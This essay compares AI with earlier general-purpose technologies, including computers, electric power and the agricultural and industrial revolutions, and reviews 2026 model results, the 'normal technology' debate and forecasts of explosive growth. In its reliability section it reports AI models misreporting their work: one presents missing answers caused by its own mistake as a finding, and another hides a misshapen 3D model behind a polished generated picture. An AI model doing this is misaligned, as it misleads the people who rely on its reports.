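The results of 2026 show how far the last stage has gone. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Hindustan Times, an engineer asked Fable to design an operating system, and in eight days it went from an empty folder to a system that runs on a laptop. Mythos found a new way to predict the structure of the protein shells that carry gene therapies, and accurately modelled 28 of the 34 it attempted. On the two-armed robot test, Fable scored 64.9%, against 27.6% for the previous version. In thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New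 Bazooka*, Anthropic says the model had no explicit training for some of the robot tasks it can now do. According to the same article, Fable also solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

Ethan Mollick's trials in One Useful Thing were even more varied. Fable turned a tiny keyboard into a games console without public instructions, and rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can operate ordinary office and web software. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

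Ten years ago, robot control, protein modelling and literary history would each have needed a separate system. A few specialised systems built for robots still beat Fable.

### Running a method and finding one

The analogy is seriously limited because a universal machine needs someone to supply the method. Turing's machine can imitate a chess-playing machine only if its tape already holds the full table of rules for playing chess. The Manchester computer of 1948 could have run today's best chess program, given enough memory and time, but nobody then knew how to write such a program.

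Someone who asks a general model to "design a better protein shell" gives it a goal but not the steps, so the model has to do the hard part of the work, which is finding them. A computer also takes the task as input, but its programmer has to work out the steps. Deep Blue and Fable both run on hardware that is universal in Turing's sense, apart from limits on memory, so universality can't distinguish narrow from general AI.

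In theory, even the search for a method can be left to a simple program. A computer could try every possible program in turn until one produced an answer that passed a check. Some programs never stop, but in 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin showed how to divide the computer's time among all the programs so that those don't hold up the rest. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ different 100-bit programs, each about as long as a dozen typed characters, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need around 40 trillion years to get through them, so a general AI has to find good methods without trying nearly every program.

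ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that tests part of this ability by putting AI systems in unfamiliar puzzle environments and measuring how efficiently they learn to solve them. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and took, on average, about half as many actions per level as people did. The score fell to 62.7% when the testers replaced OpenAI's supporting software with the benchmark's standard version. Some of the success therefore depended on the software around the model, but a chess program could not come close to 62.7% on unfamiliar puzzles.

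Real problems are often less tidy than puzzles. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) finds that leading systems still struggle when research has no fixed path, though it describes the result as tentative, with a larger sample planned. When Mollick used Fable, it chose a research question about company registration fees, found the data and wrote a paper that he thought was close to a real contribution. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything.

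### Breadth without reliability

A general-purpose computer that runs one program correctly will normally run the next one correctly too. General AI models are much less consistent from one task to the next, as the comparison with the internet showed.

Epoch AI measured this on its own work in October 2026 by giving six models 11 realistic tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against a list of what they would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

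The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work. In one task, Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models.

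The six models Hong tested in November, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also fell short of the employee standard, even though the group included the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can do the job.

Epoch is a single research group with a demanding standard, and plenty of intelligent people would also fail these tasks in their first week. The results are therefore better evidence about the models' reliability than about their generality. But an employer needs a model to be reliable before leaving it to work alone, and there is evidence of the same unevenness elsewhere. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed unaided at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involve writing the code that serves models to users.

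Good-looking work can also hide a failure. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model as part of a design project. The 3D model was misshapen, but GPT-5.5 also supplied an attractive picture of the design, made with an image generator.

### Was it one steady evolution?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, rejects a sharp break between narrow and general AI. ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* traces a line from the binary logic of the 1930s through mainframes, personal computers and the internet to AI, which could not exist without them. The main ideas of AI are also old, and the mathematics of neural networks dates from the 1940s. ITIF credits recent progress to more data and cheaper computing power rather than a fundamental breakthrough. It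 expects the distinction between narrow and general AI to fade as systems become more flexible, with no moment when everyone agrees that AGI has arrived.

Most of that history is right, but gradual technical progress can still lead to a large change in use. The ENIAC and the Manchester computer came three years apart and both used vacuum tubes, but the ENIAC had to be rewired for a new task, while the Manchester computer only needed a new program. ITIF itself calls the move from the offline world to the mobile internet life-changing, and that move also happened in many small steps.

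One reason is that people hand over a task only once the results are good enough. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate their chart-making. The model's skill may have improved gradually, but people changed how they worked when it became good enough.

Long tasks make the effect stronger. Suppose a job has 20 steps, an error in any of them ruins it, and errors are independent. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job correctly only 12% of the time. At 99% a step it succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 98% of the time. Real systems can correct some of their own mistakes, so the true figures will differ. Still, a modest improvement in accuracy at each step can turn an unusable system into a useful one.

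This reply shows only that gradual progress could bring a large change, and ITIF's evidence still counts against expecting a sudden one. Steady progress has also been expensive. Obsolete cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who observed that halving a language model's error rate took a million times as much computing power. The computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2012, and at that rate a millionfold increase takes just over nine years. Better methods have also helped, but progress could slow if companies stopped paying for this growth in computing power.

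ITIF's conclusion that gradual technological change needs only gradual responses is weaker. If use can change quickly once a system is good enough, rules may have to change quickly too, even if the engineering was slow.

### Is there a line at all?

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, calls AGI an "unscientific myth" in his paper *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). He argues that it rests on three fallacies: that machine intelligence can become limitlessly general, that machines have desires of their own, and that superior calculation would give them unlimited physical power. Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat* also reports his complaint that nobody agrees on what AGI is, and his view that AI is a collection of applications, each with its own laws and institutions.

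The history of computing partly supports Mueller. Even Turing's universal machine has limits. But it is exactly defined as a machine that can imitate every other Turing machine, and a mathematician can prove whether a given machine meets that definition. Nobody has found a comparable test for general intelligence, so "the step to general AI" sounds more precise than it is.

But matching people at most mental tasks doesn't require limitless generality, and a distinction can be useful without a sharp line. People could disagree about whether the ENIAC of 1945 was a general-purpose computer and still agree that a laptop is one and a tide predictor isn't. Similarly, Deep Blue is clearly narrower than Fable 5.2, however one classifies the systems in between.

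Mueller's description of AI as a collection of applications fitted the period of Deep Blue and AlphaFold better than it fits 2026, when one model can write an operating system and control a robot. But it still fits the way people use AI. For example, a drug regulator can judge a new protein shell without knowing what else the model that designed it can do.

His complaint about definitions is harder to answer. Epoch's list of requirements states what a system must do, and how well, for a few jobs in one office, but there is no agreed list for most of the mental work people do.

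## Electricity and the slow rebuilding of factories

The comparison with electricity is about how a useful technology spreads through an economy, so it doesn't depend on where general intelligence begins. The history gives reason to doubt that results will come quickly, since American factories had electric motors for about 35 years before their productivity rose much.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

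In 1995, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg tried to explain why whole eras of growth seem to depend on a few inventions. They argued that general-purpose technologies prompt further inventions, an effect they called "innovational complementarities".

When the electric motor improves, a toolmaker's research becomes more valuable, because the toolmaker can do more with the motor. Each new tool then enlarges the market for motors, which gives motor makers a reason to improve them again. The gains can therefore go far beyond the energy the motor itself saves.

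This loop can also run too slowly. Suppose a better motor would cost $12 million to develop and save factories $20 million, and its maker could charge enough to keep half of the saving. The maker would spend $12 million to earn $10 million, so it doesn't develop the motor, even though the maker and the factories together would have gained $8 million. A toolmaker considering designs for electric power has the same problem, and also has to guess what the motor maker will do. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that markets may produce "too little, too late" of both kinds of invention.

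Economists have applied the term "general-purpose technology" loosely. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, point out that published lists include waterwheels, railways, lasers and even the factory system, and they doubt that history has been long enough for so many separate revolutions. Lasers did not change the economy as much as electricity did. Someone who calls AI a general-purpose technology is therefore making a claim about how widely it will be used, and is saying little about how large its effects will be or how quickly they will come.

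### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) with the history of the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity. He wrote that observers in 1900 might well have noticed the same thing about dynamos.

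The explanation lies in how factories distributed power, which *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes. In most steam-powered factories, a single engine turned metal shafts about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these shafts to shorter ones, and from there to the machines. The whole system turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and a broken shaft could stop an entire room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even when a different layout would have suited the work better.

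Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. At first they usually replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept everything else. In 1895, one motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the old belts. The mill could now draw its power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor was unchanged. A shoe factory in Maine still worked this way in 1962.

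During the 1890s, some owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. They could then switch off any department that had no work. A typical factory saved 20 to 25% of its coal, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so the saving was less than 1% of the total cost.

The much larger gain came from unit drive, which put a motor on every machine. It was expensive to install because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, so a factory often needed five to seven times more motor capacity than group drive required. But once the shafts were gone, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work. Cranes could travel through the space where the shafts had hung, roofs could be lighter, and workers could move one machine without stopping the rest. The US Government Printing Office found room for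 forty more presses in the same building.

An engineering professor who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that after a switch to electric drive, output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. These were the manufacturers' own estimates, and firms that regretted switching were probably less likely to report their results. Still, even a third of that gain would be several times the saving in coal. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as the shafts and belts.

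### When productivity rose

Electric motors spread steadily after 1899, but for twenty years productivity grew no faster.

| Year | Electric share of the power driving factory machinery | Growth in output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 14% |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 12% |
| 1929 | about 78% | 72% |

The growth rates follow from historical estimates that Devine reproduces. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing shows the same break. According to David and Wright, it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

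David and Wright blame the delay mainly on old factories that still worked. An owner with a serviceable steam plant would have lost money by scrapping it, so unit drive spread chiefly when firms built new plants, as many did in the 1920s. The real price of electricity also didn't fall substantially until after about 1914, once utilities had escaped regulation by individual towns and could build large regional networks. Some engineers also remained unconvinced and were still vigorously defending group drive in 1926.

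The boom had other causes besides electricity. In the decade before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year emigrated to the United States, but the war and then new laws stopped them. By the early 1920s, the hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. These wages gave firms a strong reason to save labour and to keep reliable workers. Many firms also copied Henry Ford's assembly line. David and Wright think the boom was so large because electrification and high wages happened at the same time.

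Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a common cause, but that cause could have been electricity or wages. Output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that electrified most, which is better evidence for electricity. Evidence from individual factories is scarce because the original census records were destroyed. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) fills part of the gap with records of North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926.

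Some other countries needed less than forty years. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, yet by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. British firms could copy methods that Americans had spent decades working out. Much of the American delay therefore came from going first, and firms that adopt AI later may need less time than the first adopters. But British manufacturing gained less from electricity, perhaps partly because its schools and employers were slower to train workers for the new factories.

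David's comparison with computers had mixed success. David and Wright estimated that computers in the late 1980s had spread about as far as electric power had in American factories around 1900. The boom that followed in the mid-1990s lasted only about ten years, whereas the boom of the 1920s began an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. David and Wright warned in 1999 against using the history of the dynamo to make forecasts. They thought it could show that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a boom had to follow.

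Economists had offered three explanations for the missing gains: the statistics overlooked them, people had expected too much, or firms needed time to learn. David's later *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* argues that a new general-purpose technology is likely to produce all three effects at once. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because almost any disappointing figure fits it.

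### AI as normal technology

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this kind of history to AI in an essay called *AI as Normal Technology*. A review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, predicted that the title would lead to "constructive misinterpretation", and many readers did take "normal" to mean unimportant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reply that they expect AI to have profound effects and only mean that people should treat it like other powerful general-purpose technologies.

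They separate four stages between an invention and its effect on society. Narayanan's World Bank conference talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, gives an example of each stage, along with what slows it and how to measure it.

| Stage | Example | What slows it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowding into the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Products | An AI code editor | Unreliability, and the many small problems left at the end | Studies of how much the product helps |
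| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning curves and safety | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Changes to organisations, laws and norms | Economic indicators |

The electric motor was the method, which was then used to make a product, the machine tool with its own motor. The longest delay came during adaptation, when owners had to replace whole factories.

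Law clearly shows the gap between methods and products. An AI model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions, and a model that invents court cases is dangerous even if it scores well. Narayanan argues that slow adoption will also slow invention, because AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades partly because developers needed experience on real roads to make the cars safe enough to use there.

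Adaptation is the least predictable stage because it often requires many people to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks.

They expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, even if AI research doesn't slow down. They were puzzled when interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. In their view, neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their theory.

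One reason is that AI often speeds up parts of a job that aren't the main source of delay. Suppose a new drug needs four years of laboratory work and six years of trials and approval. If AI reduced the laboratory work to nothing, the drug would still take six years. In some fields, competition may also cancel out the gains. If the lawyers on both sides of a case can write twice as many arguments, neither client is better off and the judge has more to read.

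### Self-improving AI

The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the AI Futures Project. This nonprofit also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. The AI Futures Project calls its main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". It expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. It thinks the resulting models would be so capable that present arguments about what AI can't do would no longer matter.

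An AI company that uses its own models for research would avoid most of the delays that slowed electricity. It is both the inventor and the customer, so it doesn't have to persuade a hospital to buy anything or wait for a legislature to change the law. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* observes that *AI 2027* has superintelligence develop in relative isolation inside a laboratory, while Narayanan and Kapoor think progress depends on feedback from real-world use.

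Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the technology. A self-improved AI would still need patients for a drug trial, and their bodies would take as long as before to respond. In an interview with the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan likewise made no exception for self-improving AI. But in a footnote to their guide, he and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

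Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is strong for medicine and government, where other people control most of the steps, but weaker for AI research, where one company can control nearly the whole process apart from the supply of chips and electricity. They also doubt that self-improvement is close. The 2026 study from their newsletter supports that doubt, because leading systems had difficulty with open-ended research, but it doesn't show what would happen if systems became good at it.

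### Where electricity may be a poor guide

Even without self-improvement, AI could spread faster than electricity did because it can help with its own adoption. A general model can write the software that connects it to a company's records, draft new procedures and teach the staff to use them, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it. Electrification was slow partly because people needed time to work out what to do with motors, and AI could shorten that stage.

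People still do much of this work. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that OpenAI was sending its engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their operations. Good advice would also have done little for the factory owner of 1905, who kept the old shafts because they still made money. Companies often keep old software for the same reason. In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of its agents had built an entire operating system, reportedly from a single prompt (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Even if building an operating system becomes cheap, an office with a working one has to retrain its staff and test all its other programs before it can switch.

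Existing networks give AI a clearer advantage. Electricity needed power stations and wires before most factories could use it. AI companies have to build data centres, but people can use AI through the phones, computers and internet they already have. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new AI abilities now reach users instantly, and that this has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They suggest that this also explains why AI seems to be spreading so quickly. In the 1990s, people had years to get used to the idea of buying a computer, but today they have to decide whether to use each new AI ability as soon as they hear of it.

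Narayanan and Kapoor insist, however, that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the right kind of model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly present this as a success for product design. But it also supports their critics' case, because OpenAI removed a barrier for millions of people with one software update, whereas factory owners had no comparably easy way to replace line shafts.

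The largest difference between electricity and AI may be that electricity powered machines, while AI may act as a worker. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even the industrial revolution is too small a comparison. When machines replaced muscle, people could move to work that needed brains, but it is unclear what work would be left for them if machines could do that too.

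That argument is mainly about size, but it affects speed too. A new employee can usually start work in an existing office, with the same software and colleagues. If AI could do the same, firms would have much less to rebuild, and the history of unit drive would be a poor guide to how long they would take.

Narayanan doubts that AI can replace workers so neatly. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. Forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades, and Narayanan says this doesn't seem to be because radiologists beat AI at any particular skill. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. The example is a good reason to be wary of forecasts like Hinton's, but it involved narrow systems that read scans. It is weaker evidence about a general system that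 could also discuss the scan with a surgeon and write to the patient. In Epoch AI's tests, which are more relevant to such a system, no leading model yet worked to the standard of an employee.

A more recent critique, *AI is not normal technology* (2026), accepts that AI spreads slowly in some places but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate its impact. It also says that people like their essay mainly because they want it to be true, which may explain the essay's popularity but is not evidence for or against its argument.

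### Use and effect in 2026

Both sides have used adoption figures as evidence, although many of the figures measure only whether people have tried AI. One popular chart shows that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Facebook or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a social network has little use until a user's friends join, and that Netflix charged a subscription. They also wrote that ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million users a year later, so its growth had slowed sharply. Growth later picked up, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

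The comparison with the personal computer and the internet is fairer. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that about 39% of American adults under 65 used generative AI less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached about 20% two years after it became widely available to the public, and the personal computer had reached a similar share after three years. Generative AI therefore spread faster at first, though it had the advantage that most people already owned a device they could use it on. A personal computer in the early 1980s could cost thousands of dollars, while ChatGPT had a free version.

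These figures count anyone who uses AI, however rarely. Narayanan prefers an estimate that AI assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. If AI makes each of those hours 25% more productive, labour productivity rises by 0.125 to 0.875%, which is the range he gives. The share of working hours is the closest match to David's measure, the share of factory power that came from electric motors. On that basis, AI in 2024 was roughly where electricity had been in 1899, when motors supplied under 5% of factory power. David and Wright's warning applies here too, so this similarity is no reason to expect AI to follow the same curve over the next twenty years.

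More recent figures show wide but mostly light use of AI. A quarter of American businesses use it, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees told Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Gallup may find more use than the Census Bureau partly because employees can use a chatbot at work even if their firm has no plans for AI.

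The Census Bureau and Gallup measure AI use but don't ask whether the work improved. Surveys of single professions have the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but this included using it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

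McKinsey's survey comes closer to measuring AI's effect. In August 2026 the consulting firm reported that 37% of companies saw AI have any effect on their operating profit, a share that had not grown. The measure is still rough, because a company counts the same whether AI raised its profit by 0.1% or by 10%. Competition can also force firms to pass the gains on to customers as lower prices, so AI could make the economy more productive without making firms more profitable.

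The wide use of AI with little change in profits is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and it resembles American factories before 1919. But it isn't strong evidence against the AI Futures Project's forecast that the decisive change will begin inside AI companies, because profits at banks and retailers could stay flat until shortly before such a change. A better test of that forecast is how much research AI companies can hand over to their own models. People at OpenAI still have to do much of this research, and its agents are much better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models.

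## The agricultural and industrial revolutions

Comparing AI to the industrial revolution implies a much larger change than comparing it to electricity. Between the mid-18th and mid-19th centuries, the industrial revolution spread factories across Britain and began the sustained economic growth that continues today. The agricultural revolution, which began about 10,000 years ago, turned foragers into farmers and made the first cities possible. People who compare AI to either one are mainly making a claim about the size of its effects, though many also expect those effects to come much faster.

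### How the analogy became a definition

Holden Karnofsky was looking for causes for the Open Philanthropy Project to fund and wanted to start with the largest effects imaginable. He considered the agricultural and industrial revolutions the most significant developments in history, so he asked whether AI could match them. His *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to one of these revolutions.

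That left a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition. An AI system would qualify if it met any of these conditions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop another technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of its wages, unaided and at a similar cost.
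- It drove such a transition itself, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Neither definition requires defining intelligence. A system could be transformative without being conscious or having most human abilities, if it was good enough at a few important things. Karnofsky accepted that neither definition strictly implies the other. A system that could do most jobs but was never used outside the laboratory would meet the detailed definition, which is based on what AI can do, but not the original one, which is based on its effects.

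Because transformative AI is defined by its effects, the statement "Transformative AI will matter as much as the industrial revolution" is true by definition and can't be evidence that such AI is coming. Karnofsky separately estimated the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more.

Other people soon used "transformative" for much smaller changes, such as new software in banks. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) tries to clear up the confusion by dividing the idea into three levels. At every level, the change has to be practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will and the resources. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is.

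| Level | What changes | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One area, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important parts of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Measures of human progress and well-being, such as health and income | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

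The middle level is also called "transformative", like Karnofsky's term, but it requires a much smaller change. Electricity would qualify, whereas Karnofsky meant something as large as the whole industrial revolution. Someone who reads that AI will be "transformative" therefore needs to know which definition the writer is using.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also point out that no single technology clearly caused either revolution. Historians disagree about how much the steam engine mattered, and the industrial revolution seems to have needed a cluster of inventions. AI may be more like a cluster than a single invention, since it includes language models, computer vision and robot learning.

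### Doubling times

Economic growth is the usual measure of how extreme a change is. If output grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years. At 3% a year, roughly the world's average since 1900, it doubles in about 23 years. Davidson (2021) asks in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* whether growth could reach ten times that rate, or 30% a year, which he calls "explosive".

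| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times as large |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 4.0 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times |

A century of growth at 3% makes an economy about 19 times as large. At 30%, the same growth takes just over 11 years.

People in the AI industry have predicted nearly every rate in the table. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* lists growth forecasts of 10 to 15% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 30% or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. After ten years, the economy in Douglas's forecast would be at least 250 times as large as in Amodei's.

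### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, the economist who defended Krugman in the argument over the fax machine, tried to estimate the size of the next jump from the earlier ones. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides two million years of economic history into periods of steady growth. He later gave rounded figures in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article in IEEE Spectrum.

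| Mode | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

If another jump were as large as the last one, the economy's doubling time would fall from 15 years to three months (15 ÷ 60 years). A jump as large as the one to farming would cut it to about three weeks (15 ÷ 250 years). Even at the slower rate, the economy would double four times a year, growing 16-fold annually.

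Hanson gave a shorter range, "a week to a month", which doesn't follow from his figure of 15 years. The range may come from the model he preferred in his earlier paper, in which the industrial economy will double every 6.3 years once the transition to it is complete. Dividing 6.3 years by 250 and by 60 gives 9 and 38 days.

He also gave a reason to expect AI, rather than another invention, to cause the jump. Farming, mining, energy and transport each make up only a few per cent of a rich economy, so even a huge advance in one of them would not speed up the whole economy. Wages make up about two-thirds of income, so machines that could replace workers would affect nearly everything, and factories could build them much faster than people can raise and educate new workers. Hanson expected these machines to be computer copies of scanned human brains, and doubted that other kinds of AI would be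 able to replace workers soon. But his economic argument applies to any machine that can do most mental tasks about as well as people.

### What two transitions can support

The forecast of a jump rests on two earlier jumps, which differ by a factor of four. Two cases are too few to show whether a third will happen or how much it is likely to differ from them.

Even the number of jumps depends on the model. Hanson fitted two models to the same data. His preferred one has three growth modes and implies that the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks after the next jump. The other has four modes, because it splits the industrial revolution into two smaller jumps, and it implies a doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years. Their average errors are 1.7% and 1.8%, so the data hardly favour either. When Hanson gave each model only the data up to 1900, the three-mode model predicted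 that output would grow 22-fold by 2000 and the four-mode model predicted 35-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold, so the three-mode model, which forecasts faster future growth, was less accurate.

The data are poor. Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so the economic historian Brad DeLong inferred it from population estimates. Hanson had only two population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC.

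Growth may also have sped up gradually instead of in jumps. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a formula in which the growth rate is proportional to y^B, where y is the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth is steady. For the period since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated B at about 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. He found that under this formula, output had only about a 10% chance of being as high as it was in 1820, which is some evidence for a real jump. But he also wrote, in a discussion of the Effective Altruism Forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, that the data are so bad that "fancy math" may be no better than verbal debate.

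A curve of this kind eventually reaches infinity, so at some point it must stop matching the data. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the world's population is a little over eight billion.

The curve failed because people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) describes a loop that ran for most of history. More output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the resulting technology raised output again. Smaller families broke the loop, which would explain why income per person in the richest countries has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. The reason the curve failed matters more for AI than the curve itself, because if AI can do people's work, a richer economy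 can again produce more workers by building more computers.

This is a better argument than counting jumps, because it identifies a cause and a way AI could bring it back. But it works only if AI can replace people in nearly all important work. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, leaves open how heavily governments will regulate AI, how far physical bottlenecks will limit production, and how quickly automation could happen. Hanson was also more cautious than his numbers imply. The abstract of a later version of his paper says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

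### Ten times the industrial revolution

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, makes a stronger claim than Karnofsky's "comparable". On the 20VC podcast, he described AGI as "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed", unfolding over a decade instead of a century (The Decoder, *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions compressed*). He repeated the comparison at Stanford's business school in June 2026 (Stanford GSB, 2026).

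Ten times the effect in a tenth of the time is a hundred times the rate of change, but it isn't clear which effect Hassabis means. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post based on DeLong's estimates, world output doubled once between 1765 and 1860. A doubling is a 100% increase, and ten times that increase would make the economy 11 times as large, which over a decade requires growth of 27% a year. Ten successive doublings in the same period would make it 1,024 times as large and require growth of 100% a year. Hassabis may have been thinking of medicine and science rather than output, in which case neither figure applies.

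The same estimates show how slowly the industrial revolution began. World output took 95 years to double, growing about 0.7% a year, in the century when Britain built its railways and cotton mills. The next two doublings took 40 years each, and output began to double in 20 years or less only after 1940. The average was held down because most of the world had not industrialised by 1860, but world output in 1800 would have given little sign of a revolution.

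Workers also had to wait to benefit from industrialization. The economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker in Britain grew during the first half of the 19th century while real wages stagnated, and that wages caught up only later. Other historians think wages began to rise sooner. If AI followed the same course ten times faster, a fifty-year delay would last five years, but people who lost their jobs would still need as long as before to learn new ones.

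### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) tries to explain how such a speed-up could happen. It argues that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in roughly a decade, and it illustrates that pace by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 packed into the first ten years. In this scenario, astronauts land on the moon in 1929, the Manhattan Project begins three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis.

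Their mechanism is AI that does research. They estimate that human research effort grows about 4% a year. The computing power available to run AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together, these trends would let companies run about 25 times as many copies each year (2.5 × 10).

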